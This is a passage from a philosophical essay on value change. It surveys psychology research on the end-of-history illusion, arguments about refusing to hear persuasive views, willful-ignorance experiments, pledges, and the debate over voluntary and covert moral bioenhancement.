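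The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg found a different problem. The "illusion" could appear even if everyone knew exactly how changeable they were. Suppose a woman rates tradition at 5 out of 9 and thinks she is equally likely to end up at 3 or at 7. If she has to give a single prediction, her best answer is the average, 5. The researchers would record that as no change, although she is sure she will move by 2 points. Ten years later, she will correctly report a change of 2 in either case. If *c* is her present rating and *X* her future one, the predictors' answers measure |E(*X*) − *c*|, while the reporters' answers measure E|*X* − *c*| on average, which can never be smaller.

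According to *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013), readers of Ellenberg's blog reanalysed the data and found that the effect largely disappeared, though only some of the data sets allowed the test. Quoidbach and his colleagues had partly anticipated the problem by asking 1,163 people how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person". Reported past change again exceeded predicted future change. But the question did not mention values, and someone who answers it by picturing a single future self may still be averaging.

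### Following the same people

*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) surveyed 155 American students twice, a year apart, and 203 graduating students twice over four months. Each time, the students rated their personality and values. In the first survey they also predicted their later answers, and in the second they tried to recall their earlier ones.

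Averaged over all the measures, the students predicted slightly less change than they later remembered (an effect of 0.18 standard deviations), and much less than their two sets of ratings showed (0.72). They also remembered less change than the ratings showed (0.51). So reporters' memories may understate past change, contrary to Jarrett's suspicion. However, people rarely give exactly the same answers twice even when they haven't changed, which inflates the measured change. Ellenberg's objection also applies to the predictions.

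The direction of change is more informative, because averaging does not distort it. If people's predictions are sound, the average gain they predict should match the average gain they make. The personality ratings from the first panel, on a 100-point scale, show that it did not:

| Students | Average change predicted | Average change a year later |
|---|---|---|
| The 78 whose ratings fell | +3.6 | −12.3 |
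| The 77 whose ratings rose | +7.7 | +13.1 |
| All 155 | +5.7 | +0.3 |

Sorting people by what happened to them makes the unlucky ones look overconfident, so the first two rows overstate how overconfident people were. The last row does not have this problem. The students expected to improve, and on average they hardly did. The ratings of values showed a similar pattern in both panels. Molouki and colleagues treated a higher rating as an improvement because a separate group of 100 people had mostly said they would be pleased if each value grew stronger in them. This measure is crude, since it counts caring more about power as progress. But in the second panel, the results were much the same when the students decided for themselves which changes were improvements.

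Other tests give mixed results. In *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, Harris and Busseri (2019) used three surveys of 2,390 American adults, roughly nine years apart. About 36% expected too little change in their life satisfaction, 26% expected too much and 38% were about right. But people may well find it easier to imagine becoming happier than coming to care about different things. In *Forever young* (2024), 256 children aged 4 to 11 showed the same pattern as Quoidbach's adults. When another 83 children answered about other people, the pattern disappeared, which suggests it has something to do with how people think about themselves.

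The safest conclusion is that people underestimate how likely they are to get worse by their own standards. It is less certain that they underestimate change in general.

### Expecting to care more

In *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter*, Foad, Maio and Hanel (2020) asked 934 people in Britain, across four studies, to rate their past, present and future values side by side. Most people saw their values as changing, and they usually saw more change in their past than they expected in their future. In the largest study, with 520 members of the public, every age group expected concern for others to matter more to them in the future, relative to their other values, than it had in the past.

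Participants under 35 also expected status and success to matter more to them. This is odd, because concern for others and concern for status tend to move in opposite directions when people's values actually change. Older participants expected to care more about others and less about status. Foad and colleagues suggest that older people may have learned that they can't have everything, or that their circumstances may have changed. Three of the four samples consisted almost entirely of female students, and the form placed three columns side by side, which may have encouraged people to give higher ratings from one column to the next. Even so, the answers fit with Molouki's finding that people expect to improve.

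People also tend to expect others to come round to their views. Todd Rogers, Don Moore and Michael Norton found this in six studies of political views, scientific beliefs and tastes, reported in *The Belief in a Favorable Future* (2017). People on both sides of a question had this expectation, especially if they regarded their view as objectively correct. When the two views exclude each other, at least one side's prediction must be wrong. The studies were not about people's own future values, but someone who thinks the world is moving towards her opinions is unlikely to expect to move away from them herself.

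### How much adults' values change

Few studies have followed adults' values for long. Smallenbroek and Stanciu, in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, note that most of the evidence comes from surveys that compare people of different ages at one time. In these surveys, older people care more about others, tradition and security, and less about openness and status. But the surveys can't show whether people change as they age or whether each generation keeps the values it grew up with.

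In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) used two long German studies to separate the effects of ageing from those of year of birth. One followed 1,209 highly educated peace activists from 1999 to 2017, and the other drew on a representative sample of 19,566 people between 1990 and 2016. All the values changed until about age 40, though more slowly than in youth. Concern for others and attachment to tradition and security both grew with age. A Dutch study of 10,860 adults over eleven years found few differences between generations, which suggests that ageing explains more of the pattern than year of birth.

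*Personality traits are less stable than people think*, by Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), combines data from eight long-running studies of 166,971 participants in four countries. Most of its 32 measures, such as income and loneliness, have little to do with values, but one was how important religion was to people. The average importance of religion changed less over the lifespan than the average of any other measure. Conscientiousness changed about twice as much in total.

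So average values change slowly and in fairly predictable directions. An individual's values may change much more, because opposite changes cancel out in an average, as they did among Molouki's students. The questionnaires also miss some changes. Clara might have given honesty the same rating before and after she decided that it ruled out misleading people as well as lying to them. The landowner could rate equality as highly as ever and still find reasons it did not apply to his tenants.

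People in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, have tried to measure whether its members stay committed. In 2018 Joey Savoie, who has helped start several charities in the movement, published an informal count of a few dozen people he had known in it about five years earlier. He judged that roughly half had become much less involved, but the sample was small and limited to his acquaintances. The movement's surveys reach far more people, but those who have left are the least likely to answer. Involvement is also an imperfect guide to values. A woman with two children and a long commute may stop giving and going to meetings while caring as much as ever. Members call this "lifestyle drift" to distinguish it from a loss of values.

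### Becoming who one really is

In *The Essential Moral Self* (2014), Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols asked participants how far someone would still be the same person after losing or changing part of their mind. Participants thought changes in moral character affected this more than changes in memory, perception or taste. This helps to explain the conservative wish. If honesty and kindness are a large part of who someone is, losing them can seem like a kind of death, as the nobleman told his wife it would be.

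People may fear becoming worse more than becoming better, even though both change their moral character. In *Personal Identity and the Phineas Gage Effect* (2015), Kevin Tobia tested whether the direction of a moral change affects judgments of identity. He used the story of a nineteenth-century railway foreman whose character reportedly changed after an iron rod went through his head. In one version, a kind man became cruel after the accident, and in the other, a cruel man became kind. Participants were more inclined to say he was no longer the same person when he had become cruel.

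George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe found in *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014) that people tend to believe everyone has a "true self" that is good deep down. When someone improves, observers think the true self has emerged, and when someone gets worse, they think something has covered it up. This could explain why people can welcome improvement without feeling that they will be replaced. They expect to become more fully who they already are. In a survey by Wright and colleagues, 887 American adults rated the main personality traits as changing less over a lifetime than nearly everything else on the list. The researchers suggest that belief in a true self may be why self-help is so popular even though people think of personality as fixed. People who think they are uncovering their real selves may not count the result as a change of personality.

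Participants in these studies mostly judged strangers in very short stories, and they might judge changes in themselves differently. Saying "he's not the same person" can also be just a figure of speech. But if the findings apply to how people see their own changes, they help explain why people can want their values both preserved and improved for years without noticing a conflict.

The feeling of having stayed oneself does not help to tell growth from drift. Newman, Bloom and Knobe found that what observers took to be someone's true self depended on the observers' own moral values. The young nobleman would say that wealth had buried his true self, while the landowner he became would say that his true self had outgrown a youthful pose.

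### Whether people want to be more moral

Reynolds (2020) cites a 2016 study in which 78% of people wanted more of at least one of five broad traits, such as extraversion or conscientiousness. In *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, Sun and Goodwin (2020) asked whether people also want to change their moral character. They had 800 people rate their own traits and say how much they wanted to change each one, and 958 people who knew them well answered the same questions about them. Both groups were less keen on changes in honesty, compassion and fairness than on changes in traits less relevant to morality, such as anxiety, sociability and productiveness.

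The difference remained when the researchers took people's current trait levels into account, so participants' belief that they were already honest enough probably doesn't fully explain it. Another explanation is that people are attached to seeing themselves as good and consistent. According to a review by Leach and Iyer, this attachment can overpower the desire to improve. It may also matter that anxiety mostly hurts the person who has it, while much of the harm from dishonesty falls on other people. If Strohminger and Nichols are right, people may be wary of changing their moral traits because those traits feel central to who they are, much as some are wary of drugs that would alter them.

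Having less desire to change is different from wanting to stay the same. In two later studies with 1,818 participants in total, Sun, Wilt, Meindl and their co-authors (2023) asked each person to describe one change that would make them more moral, then asked about their reasons. PsyPost's *New study provides insights on people's motivations to be moral* (2023) reports that people were more motivated to make changes they thought would benefit themselves and, to a lesser extent, changes that would benefit others. The researchers pointed out that they had asked about improvements people might like to make, not ones they were already working on; many people will name a fault when asked but do nothing about it.

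Wanting to be more honest is also different from wanting new values. A man who wishes he lied less probably already values honesty and wants to act on it more consistently. In Callard's terms this is self-cultivation, and it puts none of his present ends at risk. Wanting to find out that he has been wrong about what matters, and to change accordingly, would be a progressive meta-preference in a much stronger sense, but neither of Sun's projects measured it.

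### How common each wish is

None of these researchers directly asked people whether they want their values to stay the same or be revised, so there is no reliable estimate of how many people want either. People's expectations are a poor guide to what they want. The nobleman expected to change and dreaded it, while a complacent man may expect to stay the same and have no view about whether he should.

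The data support some rough estimates. It is very common to want to become calmer, more sociable or more hard-working. The desire to become morally better is weaker, though many people can name a moral change they would like to make. People may rarely want their deepest values corrected, since they tend to picture their future selves as better versions of their present selves and expect others to come to agree with them.

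The conservative wish is probably widespread but mostly dormant. People treat moral decline as a loss of the self, which suggests they would not want it. But few expect it to happen to them, so few have reason to do what the nobleman did. Most people might well say they would accept a change in their values if it made them better. This conditional meta-preference leaves open whose standard of "better" applies. A more revealing survey would describe particular changes, such as Ruth gradually losing interest in poverty or Anna giving up meat after months of reading, and ask people whether they would want the same for themselves.

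## Refusing to hear arguments that might change one's values

People who want to keep their values can avoid whatever might change them, such as a book, an argument with a clever opponent, or certain company. This often looks like cowardice, and a theorem in decision theory seems to confirm that impression.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers a person's *expected utility*, which is the average worth of the possible outcomes of her choice, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose she can either act at once or look at the result of a free experiment first. If she looks, she can always ignore the result and do what she would have done anyway, so looking can't leave her worse off on average. It leaves her better off if there is some chance that the result will lead her to a better act. Write U(*a* | *e*) for the expected utility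 of act *a* given result *e*. Then

Σ P(*e*) max*ₐ* U(*a* | *e*) ≥ max*ₐ* Σ P(*e*) U(*a* | *e*).

On the left she picks the best act for each result, and on the right she picks a single act before she knows the result.

The proof uses the same utilities to predict which act she will choose after looking and to evaluate that act beforehand. This is harmless when someone checks the forecast before a walk. But if the information changes what she values, she will choose by her new utilities. She could still ignore what she has read, but she will no longer want to, so she may pick an act that her present utilities rank very low.

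Suppose Nora makes a yearly gift to a charity, and by her present values the gift is worth 10. A friend lends her a book that would lead her to a better charity, where her gift would be worth 12. The book also argues that people owe strangers nothing, and there is a probability *q* that this argument will convert her, in which case she will give nothing. By her present values, reading the book is worth 12(1 − *q*), so she should read it only if *q* is below one sixth. If *q* is one quarter, reading is worth 9, which is less than the 10 her gift is worth now.

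Defenders of the theorem usually reply that apparent exceptions just involve a hidden drawback of learning, a reply that Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, calls a piece of lore. One could say that the risk of conversion is one of the drawbacks of reading Nora's book. That keeps the theorem true, but any book that might change her ends then has a drawback, and the theorem gives her no reason to open it. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that the theorem may be false for other reasons. They instead advise making your act depend on the answer to a question, and looking first only when looking is a way to do this. Nora wants her gift to depend on which charity does the most good, but if the book converts her, the gift will depend on something else.

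### When conversion is evidence

Nora's sum treats conversion as a pure loss, as if the book might give her a disease. But she may also have a de dicto concern for the right, and the fact that an argument convinced her might be a sign that it is sound. Let *r* be the probability that the new view is right, given that the book converts her. Suppose that if it is right, keeping the money is worth 12 and giving it away is worth 0. To keep the sum simple, suppose also that the view is wrong if the book fails to convert her. Then:

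- reading is worth 12(1 − *q*) + 12*qr*;
- not reading is worth 10(1 − *qr*), because her present gift is wasted if the new view is right.

She should read the book if *q*(6 − 11*r*) is less than 1. When *r* is 0, the limit on *q* is one sixth, as before. When *r* is one quarter, the limit rises to about 31%. Once *r* passes 5/11, or about 45%, she should read the book however likely it is to convert her. If *r* is 1, conversion is just a way of learning what she ought to do, so her underlying aim stays fixed and Good's theorem applies again.

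A lot therefore depends on how the persuasion works. If Nora tends to agree with whatever she read last, her conversion is hardly evidence for her new view. A month at the preacher's retreat would weaken Marta's love for her children whether or not he was right, so she has a better case for refusing to go than for refusing to read his pamphlet at home. The people around someone can change her values in the same way. Ruth lost interest in poverty because of the company she kept, and that was no evidence that poverty matters less.

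### The dogmatism paradox

Nora might say that *r* is close to zero because she simply knows that strangers matter. The American philosopher Saul Kripke raised a puzzle about this kind of confidence in a lecture in 1972, and Gilbert Harman published it a year later:

1. If a person knows that something is true, any evidence against it is evidence against a truth, and so is misleading.
2. So she knows that any evidence she meets against it will be misleading.
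3. People should disregard evidence that they know to be misleading.
4. So once she knows something, she should disregard all future evidence against it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*, riddles like this one lead people to correct at least one deep error about knowledge or a related idea. Harman thought the error here was to overlook how new evidence can destroy knowledge, and this became the standard answer. Suppose a man knows his car is outside because he parked it there an hour ago. A neighbour then tells him she saw a truck tow it away. She mistook a similar car for his, but now that she has spoken, he no longer knows where his car is. He should therefore go and look, rather than dismiss her report on the ground that he knows.

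Harman's answer deals with evidence a person already has. It helps less with Kripke's other interest, what a person might decide beforehand. While Nora still knows that strangers matter, she can see that the book might replace this knowledge with an error, which seems a good reason not to read it. Some philosophers reply that step 2 is false, because someone can know a thing without being in a position to know that all evidence against it would mislead her. Mill's warning about certainty also applies here, since slaveholders who refused to read abolitionist pamphlets would have said they knew slavery was right.

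### Arguments one cannot answer

Jeremy Fantl defends much of what the paradox seems to allow. According to a review of his 2018 book *The Limitations of the Open Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks people can still know something after they have spent a long time with an argument against it, found the argument compelling and failed to find a flaw. Being an amateur can even help, because an amateur would probably miss a subtle mistake in a specialist's argument, so her failure to find one is little evidence that the argument is sound.

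From this Fantl concludes that people should often refuse to engage with arguments they know to be misleading. In the *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, he treats open-mindedness as willingness to change one's mind, and he thinks nobody should be willing to give up what they know just because they can't answer a clever argument. He also advises against engaging with arguments while closed-minded, which often means pretending to be open to persuasion. McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, objects that such engagement can do good without troubling deception. For example, a nurse could tell a parent who distrusts vaccines that she does not expect to change her mind, and still listen and help. Fantl replies that it is hard to help people change their minds while presenting oneself as taking an "objective stance" towards them.

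A more serious difficulty for Nora is that Fantl's permission covers only people who really know, and she has no independent way to check whether she does. Colin, two years into his cult, would say he knows his leader is wise.

Scott Alexander reached a similar policy because he doubted his own ability to judge arguments. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), he responds to a friend who complained that most people lack the skill of believing valid arguments. Alexander thinks it would be terrible if they acquired it. He expects he could out-argue the average uneducated person whether or not he was right, and he has been out-argued himself. He once read the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and found him obviously correct, then read a rebuttal and found that obviously correct, and the same thing happened with the replies. He eventually stopped letting arguments in that field change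 his mind.

Refusing to hear such arguments can be sensible for someone who is bad at telling sound ones from unsound ones. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten of the surprising arguments Nora meets is sound, and that she finds 90% of the sound ones and 60% of the unsound ones convincing. When an argument convinces her, the chance that it is sound is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.54), or about 14%, only four points higher than before she heard it. A persuasive enough AI system could put nearly everyone in this position on nearly every subject.

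Alexander could rely on historians, who know far more about the ancient world than he does. It is less clear whom someone who distrusts arguments about values should rely on. She will probably keep the opinions of those around her, and if Williams is right about moral catastrophes, some of those opinions are badly wrong. A 14% chance of taking part in a great wrong also deserves more attention than a 14% chance of being mistaken about Egyptian chronology.

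### Seeing a view from the inside

Some people can't be understood through their arguments alone. Paul (2021), in *The Paradox of Empathy*, starts from the truism that a commitment to truth requires openness to new evidence, even when it contradicts one's beliefs. To appreciate some of that evidence, a person may have to take up another's point of view, and doing so may transform her in a way that, by her current standards, would corrupt her mind. So the commitment to truth seems to require her both to consider the evidence and to protect her ability to judge it clearly.

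Paul uses this to explain one kind of standoff about religion. A believer may say that the sceptic won't see the evidence for God until she opens herself to faith. The sceptic may fear that if she did, she would lose the judgement she needs to assess that evidence. Each can accuse the other of being unable to judge the evidence properly, and the sceptic can't settle this by trying faith for a year, because they disagree partly about how doing so would affect her judgement.

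One way to resist the paradox is to deny that empathy requires stepping inside another person's view. In *Empathy and transformative experience without the first person point of view*, Cappelen and Dever reply to an earlier paper of Paul's by arguing that philosophers can account for empathy without the first-person perspective. Even if they are right, empathy might still change people. The more practical objection is that it usually doesn't change them much. Historians of witch trials learn to see why the judges were afraid without coming to want anyone burned. Paul's problem is real for a year of prayer or a long stay among zealots, but it gives little excuse for refusing to read a novel or talk with someone for an afternoon.

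### Experiments on not wanting to know

Economists have studied people who avoid information when it might oblige them to be generous. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang had participants choose between two payments for themselves and an anonymous partner. Option A gave the chooser $6 and the partner $1, while option B gave each of them $5. When choosers could see these figures, 74% picked B.

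In another version, the partner's payments had a 50% chance of being swapped, which would make A better for both people. Choosers could click a button to find out for free. Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, reports that 44% did not click, and 86% of those took the $6. Among those who clicked and found that their interests conflicted with their partner's, only 25% took it. Dana and his colleagues concluded that many people had been fair in the open version mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

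People may have left the button unclicked only out of laziness. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment on *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, replaced it with two folders, so that looking and not looking took the same effort. They also arranged the payments so that even the experimenters did not know who had chosen what. When interests conflicted, generous choices fell from 78% in the open version to 22% in the hidden one, compared with a fall from 74% to 37% in the original experiment. But Larson and Capra had only 54 students, half of whom made no choice, so each percentage is based on a handful of people.

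*Ignorance by choice* (2023), by Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, combined evidence from 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. About 40% avoided information about how their choices would affect others when they could, and the option to avoid it cut altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points. Two of the researchers, writing in Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, describe this as a fall from 55% to 39%. They add that people who asked for the information were seven points more generous than people who received it without asking. If those who stayed ignorant had merely been confused or lazy, the ones who asked should have been no more generous than average.

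Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, found that the share of participants who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73% across fourteen studies, with a median of 44%. Ignorance was much more common when it was the default than when participants had to choose it, and some of them may not have been paying attention. Spiekermann also mentions that some participants may sincerely believe fairness requires a sacrifice only when one is sure it will help, in which case they are not hiding from their own standards.

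In *Liberals and conservatives are similarly motivated to avoid exposure*, Frimer, Skitka and Motyl (2017) offered 202 Americans entry into a draw for $10 if they read eight statements against their own view of same-sex marriage, or a draw for $7 if they read eight statements supporting it. The $7 draw was chosen by 63%, with little difference between supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage. In a repeat with 245 people, the figure was 62%. There was no comparison group with neutral statements, so it is unclear how many people would have given up the chance of an extra $3 for some other reason. In a later study, American voters were about as interested in hearing from the other candidate's supporters as in taking out the rubbish, but more interested than in having a tooth pulled.

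### Protecting a value or protecting one's comfort

The information in the first set of experiments did not threaten anyone's concern for fairness. It would have shown a fair-minded person which option was fair. People who did not press the button were protecting a dollar and their good opinion of themselves. Nora, by contrast, is afraid that she will stop caring.

It helps to ask what the information would do. A man who already thinks animal suffering matters may refuse to watch a film about farms and explain that he is too sensitive. By his own values he should watch it, because the film is unlikely to make him care less about animals, and the concern he already has would make it harder for him to keep eating as he does once he had seen it.

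Frimer's participants seem mostly closer to this man than to Nora. When the researchers asked 236 Americans why they did or did not want to hear someone out, people expected listening to the other side to make them angry and tired, and to damage the relationship. The analysis did not include fear of being persuaded, so some people may have had that fear as well. Participants also preferred to hear from people who shared their taste in soft drinks or aeroplane seats, preferences that hardly anyone holds deeply.

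Refusing to learn something can occasionally protect a value. Grossman and Hua describe experiments in which a few participants chose not to learn about payoffs so that they wouldn't be tempted to be less generous. Such cases are rare, and small changes in the set-up often make them disappear. Nora could show that her motive is similar by asking her friend for the name of the better charity without the argument. If she doesn't want to hear even that, she is probably afraid of having to act on it.

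A person's motives for refusing to hear an argument are hardest to separate when he profits from the value it challenges. A planter who burns abolitionist pamphlets protects both his belief in his way of life and his income. He may sincerely think he is standing by his principles, but because he profits from slavery, he has reason to doubt it.

### Pledges and vows

In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and he orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs to be freed. Because the ropes keep him from acting on what he hears, he doesn't need to plug his own ears.

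Nora could do the same. Before she opens the book, she could sign a binding agreement that commits her to keep giving and sends the money to her present charity unless she names a better one. If the book converts her, she will lose interest in charities, and her present charity will still receive the gift, worth 10. By her present values, reading is then worth 12(1 − *q*) + 10*q*, which is more than 10 unless conversion is certain. The agreement restores the condition Good's proof relied on, because if reading would lead her astray by her present values, she will now act as if she had never read the book.

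But it has a cost if the new view is right. With *q* at one quarter and the earlier assumptions about *r*, her three options come out like this:

| Nora's choice | Conversion is probably a mistake (*r* = 0.1) | Conversion is probably correct (*r* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the book unread | 9.75 | 8.5 |
| Read it without an agreement | 9.3 | 10.8 |
| Sign the agreement, then read it | 11.25 | 10 |

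Signing is better than reading freely only when *r* is below 5/11. Above that, she would be restricting someone who probably understands the matter better than she does.

Most real pledges are looser. Members of Giving What We Can promise to give at least a tenth of their income to effective charities, but the promise is not legally binding. It relies on their conscience and on the thought of having to explain themselves if they break it. Catholic religious orders bind their members more tightly, but they do so gradually. A novice spends at least a year in the community before she takes temporary vows, and normally at least three more before she takes permanent ones, so she has some experience of the life before she gives up the freedom to leave it.

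The worst cases are those in which the mistake harms someone else. If Nora was wrong to bind herself, she loses some money she could have spent better. Suppose instead that a planter's son swears to his dying father that he will keep the estate and its slaves together. Years later he reads the pamphlets after all and sees that slavery is wrong. His oath now weighs against freeing people who had no part in it, and the more seriously he takes his promises, the longer he may keep them enslaved. The oath may also have led him to put off reading the pamphlets, because he didn't want to discover that he had sworn to do something terrible.

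An escape clause would limit the damage, but someone has to decide when to use it. That person, who would have the role of the nobleman's wife, needs sound values as well as good judgement. Nora might think of asking the friend who lent her the book, but he has read it too, so it may have changed his values as well.

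## Consent to drugs and other interventions that change values

Nora could argue with her friend's book, but a drug that changed how much she cared about strangers would give her no argument to examine. Afterwards, she might not be able to tell which of her concerns it had changed. Philosophers call the use of drugs, brain stimulation or genetic changes to improve people's moral motives *moral bioenhancement*.

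### The case for moral pills

Douglas (2008), in *Moral Enhancement*, counts a change as a moral enhancement if one can reasonably expect it to leave a person with better motives overall than she would otherwise have had. Her behavior need not improve, and ordinary self-education can qualify. Because people disagree about which motives are good, Douglas looks for changes that nearly everyone would welcome. He suggests weakening "counter-moral emotions", such as a strong aversion to certain racial groups or an impulse to violence after a mild provocation. These emotions interfere with both sympathy and fair reasoning, so people can want less of them whether they think morality depends on sympathy or on reasoning.

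If Jones tries to weaken an emotion such as a bad temper or an aversion to another race by reflecting on it, Douglas thinks she clearly has a moral reason to do so. Someone who could get the same result from a pill without side effects seems to have the same reason, and Douglas concludes that taking it is probably permissible if the choice is free. For a man who hates his own temper, the pill serves both the wish to keep his values and the wish to improve them, but a man who thinks his aversion to another race is justified would have to give up something he values.

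In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) argue that moral enhancement is urgent because human moral psychology developed in small groups with simple tools, while modern technology is giving more and more people the means to destroy life on Earth. It is also easier to do harm than good. Any driver could kill several people by steering into a crowd, but most will never have the chance to save that many. Persson and Savulescu doubt that education alone can reduce the danger enough, so they want research into biological ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. Critics reply that problems such as war and climate change also have social causes, which improving individuals' motives would not remove.

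### What drugs do to moral judgement

Nobody has yet shown that any drug reliably makes people more moral. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm in Moral Decision Making* (2015), Molly Crockett and colleagues had 175 healthy adults trade money against painful electric shocks, some for themselves and some for a stranger. Of these, 89 took either a placebo or a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that acts on serotonin, and the other 86 took either a placebo or levodopa, which raises dopamine. On a placebo, people gave up about 35 pence per shock to spare themselves and 44 pence to spare the stranger. Citalopram raised these figures to about 60 and 73 pence. On levodopa, people gave up about 35 pence in both cases, so they no longer paid more to spare the stranger than to spare themselves.

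Citalopram made people more averse to shocks, including shocks to themselves, which is not obviously a moral improvement. In an earlier experiment with a few dozen volunteers, published in 2010, Crockett's group found that the drug made people less willing to approve of killing one person to save several and less likely to reject unfair offers in a bargaining game. A utilitarian could call the first effect a moral decline, and Persson and Savulescu, who want people to have a stronger sense of justice, might regret the second.

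The evidence on stimulating the brain through the skull is no clearer. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* concludes that such stimulation will probably shift people's tendencies in some moral decisions but not others, without improving them across the board.

These results support one of the objections in Harris (2010), *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*. Harris doubts that any intervention could weaken bad aversions without also weakening good ones. A person who felt no strong aversion to someone who had tortured her family would lack something necessary for morality. Harris also thinks that racism usually includes false beliefs about the people it targets, so education is a better remedy than a drug. That seems right about many racists, although some people know that their fear is baseless and feel it anyway.

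### The freedom to do wrong

Harris's best-known objection is that a treatment that made wrongdoing impossible would make virtue impossible too. He argues that nobody can choose the good without being free to choose otherwise, and that there is no virtue in doing what one must. He quotes Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says that he made human beings "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall".

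Persson and Savulescu reply that enhancement would leave people free, whether or not people can be free when prior causes fully determine what they do. If they can, enhancement would just cause them to do what they think is good more often, as virtuous people already do. If they can't, no treatment could be completely effective on free people. Douglas adds in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* that people may have the capacity to be moral and still often fail to use it because of temptation, so a treatment could help them use it.

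The dilemma works well for a man who already wants to control his temper. He gains some freedom if the pill lets him act as he thinks he should. But the dilemma assumes that people keep their view of what is good and become better at acting on it. If a drug changes that view, a person can do what he thinks best and still be acting on values that someone else chose for him.

*Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* points out that Harris does not always separate freedom of action from having particular motives. The difference matters for Persson and Savulescu's "God Machine", an imaginary computer that predicts people's decisions and blocks the ones that would lead to atrocities. The machine doesn't change a would-be murderer's motives, so by Douglas's definition it is not a moral enhancement. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), Persson and Savulescu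 argue that the machine would leave people a great deal of freedom and that protecting victims justifies the freedom it takes away. For someone who wants to keep his values, the machine has an advantage over a drug that changes them, because it can stop him from acting without altering what he cares about.

### Compulsory and secret programmes

In 2008 Persson and Savulescu argued that everyone should have to take moral enhancements if safe and effective ones ever existed. They reasoned that the people most likely to cause a catastrophe are the least likely to volunteer. According to *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*, they have moved away from this position in more recent work.

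*Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert* (Crutchfield, 2019) goes further, arguing that if moral bioenhancement ought to be compulsory, the authorities ought to give it secretly, perhaps with childhood vaccines or in the water supply. Crutchfield assumes that the treatment is safe, effective and necessary to prevent a catastrophe. He argues that fewer people would escape a secret programme, the government would not have to fine or imprison people for refusing, and nobody would suffer from knowing about it. He also claims that secrecy protects autonomy in one respect, because people can more easily embrace their new values as their own if they don't know where those values came from.

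He concedes that an open programme is better for transparency and probably for trust, and that a secret one could destabilise a society if exposed. He also says that readers who find secret enhancement unacceptable should conclude from his argument that compulsory enhancement is unacceptable too.

Austin-Eames (2023), in *Should Moral Bioenhancement Be Covert?*, objects that Crutchfield weighs a sure loss of transparency against a reduction in risk of unknown size. He imagines that the British government had disguised Covid-19 vaccines as flu vaccines. Since only about 3% of people in the United Kingdom were refusing the vaccine in the summer of 2021, the deception would have protected few extra people and risked a great deal of public trust. Austin-Eames also argues that people can refuse a treatment only if they know about it. If they know, they can decide for themselves whether to refuse,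 even if they might face a penalty.

Another critic, Zambrano, argued that people who knew about the programme could reject the values it gave them. Austin-Eames doubts this, because a woman who learned that somebody had manipulated her into wanting to help her family could not simply stop wanting to. So people would have to object before the treatment, and they cannot do that if the programme is secret.

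Crutchfield's point about embracing new values is the weakest part of his case. Secrecy makes approval easier to obtain by hiding the fact that might lead people to withhold it, which Colburn calls covert influence. The administrators would also have to decide which motives count as better. They might be as wrong as the doctor who favoured forced sterilisation in the 1920s, and outsiders could not correct a decision they had never heard of. Crutchfield suggests that the administrators might keep the secret more faithfully if they had taken the treatment themselves, but that would also change the values of the only people who could notice a mistake.

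### Becoming a vampire

A voluntary treatment avoids these problems, but consent to it raises another. In *Vampires and life decisions* (2014), an essay on Oxford University Press's blog, L. A. Paul imagines that you have a single chance to become a vampire. One painless bite would give you strength, new senses and immortality. You would drink the blood of humanely farmed animals and wake in a coffin each night. All your friends have already accepted. They say they would never go back, but they can't explain to a human what being a vampire is like.

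Paul calls such an experience *transformative* because it changes a person in two ways. It teaches her what something is like, which she could not have learned otherwise, and it changes her core preferences. The first change makes it hard to predict how good the new life would be. The second raises the nobleman's problem of whose assessment should count, since the human and the vampire judge by different values. A vegan might find a vampire's diet repulsive now and delicious after she becomes one. Her friends' contentment as vampires doesn't settle whose assessment should count, just as Colin's contentment with his cult didn't settle it in his case.

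Some philosophers think Paul exaggerates how little people can know in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports several replies about becoming a parent, her main real-life example. Someone who has cared for a much younger sibling already knows something about parenthood, and a person with a good imagination might be able to extrapolate from an evening of babysitting. Paul answers that if these experiences taught someone what parenthood is like, parenthood will not be transformative for her. But even perfect foresight would not solve the second problem, because the vegan could know exactly how much she would enjoy the blood and still not know whether that counts in favour of the change.

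Paul suggests choosing according to whether one wants to discover who one will become. Callard's objection to a general taste for new preferences applies here too. Curiosity would also be a strange reason to take a moral pill, since a person can be curious about becoming crueller.

### Treatments that already change people

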